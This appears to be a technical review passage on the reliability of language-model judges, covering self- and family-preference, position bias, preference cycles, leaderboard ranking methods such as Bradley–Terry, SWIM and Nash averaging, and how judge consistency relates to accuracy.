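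In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models from 2024 and never showed a judge its own answers. They defined a candidate family's support as its average score, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

Comparing the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives the others mostly measures how good each family's answers are, rather than family preference. The results of this comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' Bradley–Terry scores. By this measure, the Qwen judge appears strongly biased, since it gave Qwen answers 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, while the Yi judge appears neutral, with 0.497 for Yi answers and 0.501 for the others.

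Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' support for the same family. Support from the other three judges was 0.544 for Qwen answers and 0.421 for Yi answers, in both cases 0.076 lower than support from the family's own judge. The gap was 0.084 for Gemma and 0.034 for Llama. Adjusting for human opinion on a sample of 248 comparisons left the effect almost unchanged, although the two human raters agreed on only about two-thirds of the comparisons they labelled.

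Newer models show family preference too. In the medical test, judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 places closer to first than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's own answers, so Ansari and colleagues do not claim a separate preference for the other model in the family. Their two averages do allow an estimate. Let x be a judge's favour for its own answers and y its favour for those of the other family member, both relative to judges from other families. Then:

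(x + y) / 2 = 1.27

x − y/7 = 1.22

The second equation contains y because one of the seven outside judges belongs to the same family. Solving gives about 1.4 places for x and 1.2 for y, so most of the favour seems to extend to the family.

A judge might also favour models trained on its output, a problem known as preference leakage. Li, Sun and colleagues studied it in 2026, and Awuni and colleagues distinguish it from family preference. Preference leakage could benefit a model from a different company, and a comparison by family name would miss this.

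### Familiar text and authorship labels

The family experiment also tested whether familiarity could explain the family effect. Judges gave each token in their own family's answers a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They warn that this doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the effect, because some other factor could make text both easier to predict and more highly rated. A direct test would vary how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

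Other evidence suggests that familiarity only partly explains judges' preferences. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, studied how judges compare answers in different languages. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for judging, the correlation between preference and perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. The model favoured English answers over Chinese ones even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

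Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's choices on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. A simple classifier could still identify the right model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

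Of the ten judges, three scored their own choices significantly higher than other models' choices, and two scored their own significantly lower. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, a self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything the same scores. Excluding judges after seeing their scores weakens this result, but a second analysis that kept all ten and let the effect vary between judges also found no significant self-preference. This fits the view that judges respond to style rather than authorship itself.

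However, telling a judge that a selection was its own affected the score. Chae and colleagues labelled the same selections as the judge's own or as another model's, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of their true source. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

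Ansari and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction. Showing judges the name of the model that wrote each answer reduced self-preference from 1.24 to 1.15 places. One possible reason the results differ is that a model may not know its own product name, whereas the words "your own selection" are unambiguous. Hiding the names therefore does little to prevent self-preference, which was already present without them.

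### Why consistency checks miss self-preference

Position bias and intransitivity both appear as contradictions among a judge's verdicts, but self-preference can occur without them. Suppose models A, B and C have quality scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. One judge uses these scores, while another, from A's model family, always adds 1.5 to A's score. Both judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, and neither has a position bias.

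| Win rate | Neutral judge | Judge from A's family |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| A against C | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| B against C | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Resulting ranking | C, B, A | A, C, B |

The second judge moves A from last place to first, but its win rates are the same in both presentation orders, so swapping the order changes nothing. The win rates also fit a single set of scores (1.5, 0.5 and 1), so they contain no preference cycle and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. More repetitions would only confirm the wrong ranking, which could then affect a leaderboard or a training reward.

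The second judge's verdicts alone cannot reveal the bonus, because a neutral judge would give the same verdicts if A really were 1.5 points better. Checking its verdict on B and C doesn't help, since both judges agree about that pair. Detecting the bonus requires a comparison with something outside the judge. Another judge is enough if it does not share the bonus, but a panel of judges that all favour A would agree with one another and still be wrong.

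The bonus becomes visible if it depends on the opponent. If the second judge adds it only when A faces C, then A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, which is a preference cycle.

A large constant bonus can even make a judge look more consistent. Suppose both judges have a position bias b of 0.75 and no noise. The neutral judge changes its verdict on two of the three pairs when the order is swapped, because A and B are only 0.5 apart, as are B and C. The second judge gives A a bonus of 3, which puts A so far ahead that swapping the order changes only the verdict on B and C.

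Order swapping can also hide self-preference, because a changed verdict counts as a tie. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the verdict changed on 55.4% of pairs. The average family preference was 0.067 over all pairs, but 0.211 over those with stable verdicts. The higher figure suggests that a judge with a strong position bias can appear less partial to its family than it is, although it isn't a corrected estimate, because it comes from a selected group of pairs and judges.

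## How inconsistent verdicts become rankings

A leaderboard lists its models in a single order even when the judge's verdicts fit no single order. That order then depends on how the leaderboard combines the verdicts.

### One cycle, three leaders

Suppose a judge compares models A, B and C on many prompts. A beats B on 90% of them, B beats C on 60%, and C beats A on 60%. The table shows each model's win rate against each possible baseline, counting a baseline's win rate against itself as 50%.

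| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Resulting ranking | C, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, A |

Each model comes first in one ranking and last in another. A reader who sees only one ranking can't detect the inconsistency. If A is the baseline, for example, the judge never compares B with C.

Xu and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline affects rankings on AlpacaEval. GPT-4-Turbo compared 20 models with one another, and the researchers built 20 rankings, each with a different model as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all of them. An average of 61% kept their place between any two rankings.

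These percentages don't show how far the models moved. When two neighbours swap, both change rank, so four such swaps would move 40% of the models. Sampling error probably explains some of the swaps, because two nearly equal models can easily change places on a set of 805 prompts.

The rankings disagreed even though no three models formed a strict cycle. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level with each other, so under strong stochastic transitivity they should do equally well against any third model. But GPT-4o's win rate against Claude 3 Opus was 0.68, and GPT-4-Turbo's was 0.72. The standard error of each rate is up to 0.016, so this gap alone is weak evidence. GPT-4-Turbo was also judging its own answers, and the same gap could appear if its preference for them varied with the opponent.

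Xu and colleagues did find a strict cycle when they picked one judgment at random for each pair and prompt instead of averaging all four, two in each order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. Over 50 repetitions of the random selection, the soft deviation between whole models averaged 0.00054, compared with 0.00040 using all four judgments.

### What Bradley–Terry returns on a cycle

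A round-robin needs no baseline, and the usual next step is to fit a Bradley–Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that this compresses the data heavily. Twenty models have 190 pairwise win rates, which a Bradley–Terry model describes with 19 free parameters.

Even when the win rates contain a cycle, the fitting program finds the scores that make the verdicts most probable. If the judge compares every pair equally often, the best scores satisfy one equation for each model i:

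Σ p(i,j) = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(i) − s(j))))

Both sums run over all models j other than i. The equation comes from setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to s(i) to zero. The left side adds up model i's observed win rates, so it is the Borda score multiplied by the number of opponents. The right side adds up the win rates that the fitted scores predict. The fit therefore reproduces each model's average win rate, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

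The Bradley–Terry order is therefore the same as the Borda order. Adding ½ to both sides for the model's comparison with itself gives every model the same list of opponents. If model i has a higher Bradley–Terry score than model k, its predicted win rate is higher against every opponent, because the logistic function is strictly increasing. The sum of its predicted win rates is then higher too, and so is its Borda score. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that this step requires a strictly increasing function. If the function is flat in places, two models with different Bradley–Terry scores can have the same Borda score.

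In the example, the Borda scores are 0.65 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.35 for B. The Bradley–Terry scores are 0.42, 0 and −0.42.

| Pair | Observed win rate | Win rate predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B against C | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C against A | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The ranking is A, C, B, which contradicts two of the three results. It puts C above B although B beats C, and A above C although C beats A. A leads because its win over B is so large. Readers can't detect the cycle from the scores alone, but they can by comparing the last two columns.

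One can also separate the cycle from the ranking before fitting anything. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits the preferences into a part that comes from score differences and a part that circulates around loops. In the example, the log-odds are 2.20 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. These add up to about 3 around the loop, whereas score differences alone would add up to zero. The circulating part is therefore about 1 per pair, and subtracting it leaves scores of 0.60 for A, 0 for C and −0.60 for B.

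The order is the same as in the Bradley–Terry fit, but the gaps are wider. The paper warns that this mismatch can occur with win–loss data, where comparing every pair equally often does not guarantee that a Bradley–Terry fit recovers the part that comes from score differences.

The Bradley–Terry order is no longer guaranteed to match the Borda order if the judge compares some pairs more often than others. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that if some pairs are missing, the two orders can differ even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. A model compared only with weak opponents has a high average win rate, and the Bradley–Terry fit corrects for this.

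When the verdicts are cyclic, the winner can depend on how often the judge compares each pair. In the example, suppose the judge compares A with B less than a quarter as often as it compares the other two pairs. A's large win over B then has little weight, and the Bradley–Terry order reverses to B, C, A, even though the win rates are unchanged.

### How the other entrants affect the order

A round-robin ranking also depends on which models take part. Suppose a fourth model, D, joins the example. It wins half its comparisons with A and B but loses to C 90% of the time. The Borda scores become 0.63 for C, 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.37 for D, so C overtakes A even though no result among the original three models has changed.

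This can't happen if all the win rates, including the newcomer's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because a newcomer then never helps a lower-ranked model more than a higher-ranked one.

Adding copies of a model can have the same effect as adding a new one. Each extra copy of C lowers A's average, because C beats A, and can raise B's, because B beats C. With five copies of C instead of one, the order in the example reverses to B, C, A. If A's win rate against B were 0.65 instead of 0.90, two copies of C would be enough.

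Real leaderboards rarely include exact copies of a model, but they often include closely related ones. Four of the 20 models that Xu and colleagues compared came from OpenAI's GPT-4 line. A fixed-baseline leaderboard doesn't have this problem, because adding a model doesn't change any other model's win rate against the baseline.

### How much round-robin scoring helps

Xu and colleagues compared the AlpacaEval leaderboard and their own round-robin ranking with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is based on differences in place, and Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column shows how many of the 190 pairs are in opposite orders, calculated from the Kendall correlation.

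| Ranking | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round-robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

Length control is a statistical adjustment that removes the advantage judges give to longer answers. It corrected 18 pairs on AlpacaEval, while the round-robin corrected five without length control and four with it. The judge's preference for length therefore affected agreement with human voters much more than using a single baseline did.

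It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from handling intransitivity. The round-robin used ten times as many comparisons as the fixed-baseline ranking, and more data would reduce noise even with a perfectly transitive judge. A fairer test would give the fixed-baseline ranking the same number of comparisons, spread over more prompts.

The method of counting wins made little difference. Without length control, fitting the scores to the judge's win probabilities left 30 pairs in the wrong order. Counting each comparison as a win or a loss left 32, and adding a tie band left 31.

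The main drawback of a round-robin is its cost. Xu and colleagues propose a cheaper schedule, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which borrows from Swiss-system chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results. It builds the ranking one model at a time:

1. Start with one model, chosen at random, as the ranked group.
2. Pick a new model at random and compare it with a random member of the group on all the prompts.
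3. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the results so far.
4. Compare the new model with the member whose score is closest to its own, leaving out those it has already met, and fit the scores again.
5. Repeat step 4 until the new model has met about log₂(s) opponents, where s is the size of the group. Then add it to the group and return to step 2.

This takes 65 pairings instead of 190 for 20 models, and 567 instead of 4,950 for 100 models. It needs fewer because it skips opponents that are clearly much better or worse than the new model.

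Xu and colleagues compared the methods on random subsets of the 20 models, with 2,000 trials for each subset size and no length control. SWIM's rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the full round-robin's did, and both did better than AlpacaEval's at every size. But SWIM pairs closely matched models, and GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were most often intransitive for such models. SWIM also compares only some pairs, so if the models form a cycle, the final order can depend on the schedule.

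### Removing the fewest verdicts

Other methods treat a cycle as a mistake and repair it before ranking. They represent each win as an arrow from the winner to the loser, then remove the smallest set of arrows needed to break every cycle, called the minimum feedback arc set. The remaining arrows are consistent with a ranking.

In the example, removing any one arrow breaks the cycle, so the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B are equally good solutions. If larger wins count for more, the method keeps A's win over B and removes one of the two 60% results. That leaves A > B > C or C > A > B, so C comes either last or first, whereas Bradley–Terry puts it in the middle.

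Gupta and Kumar tested this repair on their judges' coherence verdicts. They ranked eight summarisation systems using five methods and compared the results with a ranking based on human scores. Copeland's method counts how many opponents each system beats, while Schulze's takes two systems and compares the strongest chain of wins in each direction. The five methods gave only two different sets of Kendall correlations with the human ranking.

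| Judge | Win rate, Bradley–Terry or Copeland | Schulze or fewest arrows removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.714 | 0.643 |

Removing arrows helped with one judge, hurt with another and made no difference with the other two. Eight systems make 28 pairs, and each of the two changes amounts to one pair switching order. Gupta and Kumar conclude that cycles were too rare for removing arrows to matter. That is reasonable for these data, but a test with eight systems and 30 articles could not detect a small benefit.

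Mistral-Small had the most cycles of the four judges, yet none of the methods improved its ranking. That ranking put 13 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, about as many as a random ranking would. Removing contradictions can't help much when the consistent part of the verdicts is also wrong.

### Combining several judges before ranking

Cycles might be easier to repair if several judges vote on each pair. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a method that merges several judges' verdicts and then removes the cycles. They published a later version, PGED, in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2026).

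For each prompt, the method adds up the judges' preferences on every pair of answers and uses the totals as the arrows' weights. It then removes a set of arrows with a small total weight so that no cycles remain. Finding the set with the smallest total weight is too slow for large graphs, so the method uses a fast approximation. Each answer's rank depends on how many others can be reached from it along the remaining arrows. To rank models, the method combines the rankings from all the prompts.

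Hu and colleagues tested the method on 30 models from AlpacaEval with four open models as judges. They measured the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking and averaged it over five ways of combining the prompts.

| Method | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, cycles kept | 69.7% |
| Best single judge, cycles removed | 70.4% |
| Four judges merged, cycles kept | 70.7% |
| Separate graph for each judge, cycles removed | 67.3% |
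| Four judges merged, cycles removed | 72.5% |

Removing the cycles from the merged graph adds 1.8 points. Merging the judges' graphs before ranking scores 5.2 points higher than ranking with each judge separately and then merging the rankings, probably because rankings don't record the size of each preference.

The reference in this test was AlpacaEval's own leaderboard. Hu and colleagues justify this choice by the leaderboard's strong correlation with Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4-Turbo produces the AlpacaEval leaderboard by comparing each model with one baseline. A higher correlation with it therefore shows closer agreement with another judge model, and is only indirect evidence of agreement with people.

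A second experiment used AlpacaEval again, along with four benchmarks that avoid this problem because their answers can be checked. Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question, and the judges chose the best. Cycles were common. When GPT-4o compared the ten answers, its verdicts contained a cycle on 64% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and on 38% of the mathematics problems from MATH.

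When three small judges were combined, removing the cycles raised the share of correct choices from 69.3% to 70.7% on HumanEval and from 74.3% to 75.6% on MATH. The largest gain was on HumanEval with Qwen2-72B as the only judge, from 61.0% to 68.9%.

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the three small judges outperformed the much larger Qwen2-72B. Averaged over the four benchmarks with checkable answers, the small judges scored 62.0 with cycles removed, and Qwen2-72B scored 58.6 with its cycles left in. Removing Qwen2-72B's cycles as well raises its score to 61.0, which closes about 70% of the gap.

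The method provably recovers the true order with high probability if there are enough judges, each judge gets each preference wrong less than half the time, and the judges' errors are independent. Judges that share a bias, such as a preference for long answers or for one model family, violate the independence assumption. Their errors add up in the merged graph, and the repair may leave these errors in place because they need not form cycles.

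### The most probable order

An alternative to deleting arrows is to choose the order that makes the observed win rates most probable. This is the order with the highest total when we add up the log-odds of each model beating every model ranked below it. In the example, the orders A, B, C and C, A, B both total 2.20, while the Bradley–Terry order A, C, B totals 1.39.

Finding the best order becomes very slow as the number of models grows. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, found a fast exact solution for a special case in which two numbers per model describe all the log-odds:

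log-odds of i over j = x(i) · y(j) − y(i) · x(j)

If y is 1 for every model, this reduces to the difference x(i) − x(j), which is the Bradley–Terry model. Other values of y allow cycles. The two numbers define an arrow for each model, and the algorithm, CloseSort, works with these arrows:

1. Add a closing arrow, so that all the arrows sum to zero.
2. Sort the arrows by direction, anticlockwise.
3. Begin the ranking immediately after the closing arrow.

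This works because the arrows form a closed polygon when laid end to end, and twice the polygon's signed area equals the total log-odds of the corresponding order. Sorting the arrows by direction gives the polygon with the largest area, and therefore the best order.

Real verdicts fit this special case only approximately. Liu, Chen and Yan tested the algorithm on Arena-Hard, using ten judges' scores for 63 systems. They formed 3,600 small data sets, each with one judge, five questions and seven systems of similar ability. The two-number description captured 89% of the variation in the log-odds, measured by squared size. The results contained a cycle in 34.7% of the sets.

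These cycles appeared only when the researchers combined five questions, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. The judges had scored each answer separately, and the researchers turned the scores into wins, losses and ties, so the results on any single question always fit a ranking. Combining prompts can therefore create a cycle even when the judgments on each prompt are consistent, although in the AlpacaEval test it made cycles disappear.

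On the sets with cycles, the shortfall from the best possible total was 44% smaller for CloseSort's orders than for orders based on average log-odds. The paper calls the log-odds method Borda, although the usual Borda score uses win rates. Over all 3,600 sets, Copeland's count of opponents beaten did slightly better than CloseSort.

The experiment compares the orders only with the verdicts, not with human rankings, so it doesn't show that the most probable order is the most accurate. CloseSort's speed matters little for short leaderboards, because an exact search for 18 models takes only 0.44 seconds, compared with 52 millionths of a second for CloseSort.

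### Ratings that ignore duplicates

Nash averaging, a method from game theory, treats a cycle as a tie. It uses a game in which two players each choose a model, and the player whose model wins more often gains the difference in win rates. At equilibrium, each player mixes the models so that the other can't gain by changing strategy. A model's rating is its expected result against this mix.

For the cycle in the example, the equilibrium mix is one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C. Against this mix, A's large win over B exactly offsets its smaller but more frequent loss to C. B and C also break even, so all three models have the same rating. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes the method's main advantage, that adding copies of a model doesn't affect the other ratings. If a second copy of C enters, the two copies share C's two-thirds of the mix.

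In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to prompts. In their game, one player chooses a prompt and two others each choose a model. The prompt player gains when the prompt clearly separates the two models. The researchers also designed a rule for choosing among several equilibria, because the usual rules are sensitive to duplicates.

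The researchers tested the method on 17 models and the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. On the original prompts, the equilibrium ratings put most models within one or two places of their Elo ranking. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. After 250 copies, the model had dropped well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500. The researchers warn that the results are not an objective ranking and that self-preference may have affected them, since Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge.

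Ignoring duplicates isn't always desirable. If many users ask for help with the same kind of programming task, a leaderboard for those users should probably give that task more weight. The equilibrium ratings also depend heavily on a small set of prompts that separate the strongest models, so they measure something different from an average over all prompts.

The counterargument is that averages encourage developers to specialise. In a simulation by Liu, Gemp and colleagues, each new model had to achieve the highest Elo rating so far, and the models became increasingly specialised in whichever skill the prompts tested most. Their skills stayed more balanced when the simulation used equilibrium ratings instead.

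### Leaderboards with human voters and with judge models

The same Bradley–Terry model can be fitted to human votes or judge-model verdicts, but the data differ. On Chatbot Arena, different people vote on different pairs and use their own prompts, so a cycle in the combined results may reflect differences between voters or prompts. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the prompts are fixed and one judge model can compare every pair, so researchers can check its consistency directly.

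A judge model often ranks answers that include its own or those of related models. If it favours them, the choice of judge can affect which models rank highest. Human voters can also be biased, but they can't favour their own writing, because models wrote the replies.

In the medical test by Ansari and colleagues, this effect is large enough that switching between two recent models as judge changes the winner, because each ranks itself first. Claude Opus 5 gave its own answers an average place of 1.0 among the eight models, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own an average of 1.4. Any two models' average places must add up to at least 3, so no other model can have averaged better than about 1.6 with Terra as judge.

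A similar calculation places GPT-5.6 Sol first or second in its own ranking, although it came fourth overall. Self-preference changes a ranking only if it is larger than the gap between the models, so Qwen 3.8 27B stays near the bottom even in its own ranking.

Averaging over a panel reduces the effect of each judge. The seven other judges gave Sol's answers an average place of 4.7, and including Sol's own verdict would improve this only to 4.3. But the results still depend on which judges are on the panel. In Awuni and colleagues' test of four model families, panel composition changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced by family. This figure covers single comparisons, so it doesn't show how many places the models would move on a leaderboard.

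*Re-Search* (2026), which tested models in a questioning game about research papers, found family preference, but it had less effect on the order. Three judges from different families scored the players. Relative to the other two judges, each judge scored its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points more generously than it scored the other players. The judges differed much more in general strictness, with Gemma-4-31B scoring every player about 1.2 points higher than the other two judges did. Yet Gemma still came second when GPT-OSS-120B was the only judge, and the Qwen judge ranked its own family last.

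## Whether a consistent judge is an accurate judge

Testing a judge's accuracy is expensive because someone has to supply the right verdicts, whereas testing its consistency only takes more verdicts from the same judge. Feng and colleagues estimate that a full run of SAGE, their consistency test, costs less than $7, while paying people to make the same 19,500 comparisons would cost about $82,000. If consistent judges were also accurate, consistency tests could replace accuracy tests, but researchers disagree about how far they can.

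### Consistency and error rates

Feng and colleagues compared the consistency of 13 judges with their error rates on two benchmarks that have correct answers. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, each pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one written to look appealing. RewardBench 2 provided labels for 599 of SAGE's questions. The table shows the Spearman correlations.

| SAGE score | Error rate on LLMBar | Error rate on RewardBench 2 |
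|---|---|---|
| Pair instability | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Fewest changes to reach a ranking | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The two rows are nearly the same because flips account for almost all of the second score.

There is also a logical reason to expect a link. If the correct verdicts form a ranking, a judge has made at least as many errors as the minimum number of changes needed to turn its verdicts into a ranking. On SAGE's hard sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed 4.08 changes out of 30, so at least 13.6% of them were wrong, whatever the correct ranking is. For Llama-3.1-8B, the minimum is 29.6%.

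A judge's contradictions set a minimum for its errors but no maximum. A judge that always picks the longer answer never contradicts itself, but it can be wrong about most pairs. Self-preference can be just as consistent. The judges that Norman and colleagues found to be repeatable but position-biased also pass any test that only reruns the same prompt. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that reliability and validity place no bound on each other. Whether that holds depends on how one defines the two terms. For single verdicts, low reliability limits validity, since two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

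A judge could pick an appealing but wrong answer in both orders and still look consistent. The correlation of 0.80 on LLMBar suggests that this did not happen often enough to hide the link between consistency and accuracy.

However, the 13 judges range from small open models to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models may be better at both tests. A high correlation across that range doesn't show that consistency can separate judges of similar ability. SAGE ranks GPT-5-Chat seventh on the easy sets and eighth on the hard ones, both times behind a Qwen model with only four billion parameters, which would be surprising if the ranking reflected accuracy.

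Qian and colleagues provide further evidence that a judge's consistency is some guide to its accuracy. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to several judges at once and estimated each judge's reliability from the verdicts alone. The estimates correlated strongly with how rarely a judge's verdicts formed cycles. Rankings that used these estimates agreed with human ratings better than rankings that gave every judge equal weight.

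Other studies found consistent judges that agreed poorly with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Llama's correlation with the average score from nine people was 0.275 and Qwen's was 0.340, so the more consistent judge was slightly less accurate. The judges scored answers one at a time, and the study did not test order swapping.

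*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compared two much newer judges on research ideas. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict in at least 89.0% of comparisons when the order of the ideas changed, and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 80.3%. On a sample of 150 comparisons, the two judges agreed exactly with people at almost the same rate, 63.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. This is only weak evidence that consistency makes no difference, because the people agreed with each other on only 44.0% of the comparisons. Many of the mismatches between people and models also involved ties rather than opposite preferences.

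Two judges can each be consistent and still disagree. In Yagubyan's repeated comparisons, repeated verdicts from the same judge usually matched, but the two judges agreed on only 76% of the questions. If one answer in each pair is better, at least one judge is wrong on each of the other 24%.

### Why errors on close pairs may cost less

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the usual consistency measures give most weight to the wrong pairs. Their argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model, where the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts on a pair differ by exactly the score gap:

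log p(A,B) − log p(B,A) = s(A) − s(B)

If A's score is 0.2 higher than B's, A should win 55% of the time, and reversing a verdict for A lowers the log-likelihood by 0.2. If the gap is 3, A should win 95% of the time, and the same reversal lowers the log-likelihood by 3. Ordinary noise can explain a flip on the first pair, but a flip on the second is strong evidence of a mistake. Yet a flip rate counts both equally, and most flips occur on close pairs. Raw agreement with human verdicts has the same problem, since people also disagree most on close pairs.

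The log-likelihood measures how surprising a verdict is, not how far it moves the scores, so it does not by itself show that errors on pairs with a large score gap distort a ranking more than errors on close pairs. In a round-robin, the Bradley–Terry order is the order of win counts, and reversing one verdict moves one win from A to B whether the gap between their scores is 0.2 or 3.

The argument's stronger point is that errors on pairs far apart in the ranking push an item's score in one direction, while errors on close pairs tend to cancel. An item in the middle of the ranking has close neighbours on both sides, so its mistaken wins over stronger neighbours offset its mistaken losses to weaker ones. Errors can only lower the best item's score and raise the worst item's.

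For example, suppose a judge ranks ten texts correctly except that it flips a coin on the 15 pairs that are at least five places apart. On average, the best text wins 6.5 comparisons instead of 9, and the worst wins 2.5 instead of 0. The gap between them shrinks from nine wins to four, so chance can easily reorder neighbouring texts. If the judge instead flips a coin on the 17 pairs that are one or two places apart, the best text wins 8 comparisons on average and the worst wins 1. The gap is still seven wins, even though more verdicts are random.

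Brocai and Becker tested the idea in a simulation. They gave each item a true score, used the Bradley–Terry probabilities to draw simulated human verdicts, and created judges that agreed with exactly 60% of those verdicts. The judges differed only in where their disagreements fell, from evenly across all pairs to mostly on pairs of items that were far apart. The more the disagreements fell on these far pairs, the less the judges' rankings correlated with the true ranking, and the drop was sharp.

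The effect shrinks if agreement is higher, because all the judges then come close to the true ranking. It also shrinks if a judge chooses at random on close pairs instead of actively choosing the wrong answer. Where the errors fall therefore matters most for weak judges.

### Tests on school texts and essays

The same researchers then tested six small judges on two collections of 200 texts that people had rated. For CLEAR, a collection of reading passages, teachers had compared pairs of passages and chosen the one that was easier for students to understand. For ASAP 2.0, a collection of student essays, raters had given each essay a mark from 1 to 6. Every judge saw each pair in both orders.

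The table shows the results on CLEAR. Close pairs are the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in human score, and far pairs are the quarter with the largest.

| Judge, on CLEAR | Position consistency, all pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.788 |
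| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.676 |

Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on 78% of the pairs when the order of the texts was swapped, and in every such case it had picked the first text both times. Its ranking was still not significantly worse than that of GPT-5.4-nano, which changed its verdict on only 22%. Counting each changed verdict as a tie removed most of the position bias, and the remaining verdicts were enough to rank the texts roughly.

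Strict cycles made up 0.0% of triads for every judge on both collections. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano are 2026 models, so this adds newer evidence for the low cycle rates found earlier. But order swapping turns many possible cycles into ties. These texts also differ widely on a fairly simple scale, so chatbot answers might produce more cycles.

Nearly all the violations were indifference violations, which affected 3.6% to 29.3% of triads. The overall violation rate was closely correlated with the flip rate (0.93), so measuring transitivity added little information beyond the flip rate, as in SAGE.

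Brocai and Becker then compared each measure with how well the judge's ranking matched the human one, treating each judge on each collection as one data point. The first column of results below comes from their paper, and the other two are calculated from their results for individual judges.

| Measure | Both collections (12 points) | CLEAR (6 points) | ASAP 2.0 (6 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, all pairs | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
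| Consistency, close pairs | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Consistency, far pairs | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Across both collections, only consistency on far pairs significantly predicted ranking accuracy. The direction of position bias correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.13). GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first text in 97% of its flips on CLEAR and in 3% on ASAP 2.0, yet ranked both sets of texts reasonably well.

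Overall consistency may still be informative despite these results. With 12 points, a correlation of 0.56 has a confidence interval from about 0 to 0.86, which includes the 0.80 that SAGE found on LLMBar. The interval should probably be wider, because the 12 points come from only six judges. On the student essays alone, overall consistency did as well as in SAGE. It did worse on CLEAR mainly because of Gemma-3-12B, which had the best ranking but the second-lowest consistency.

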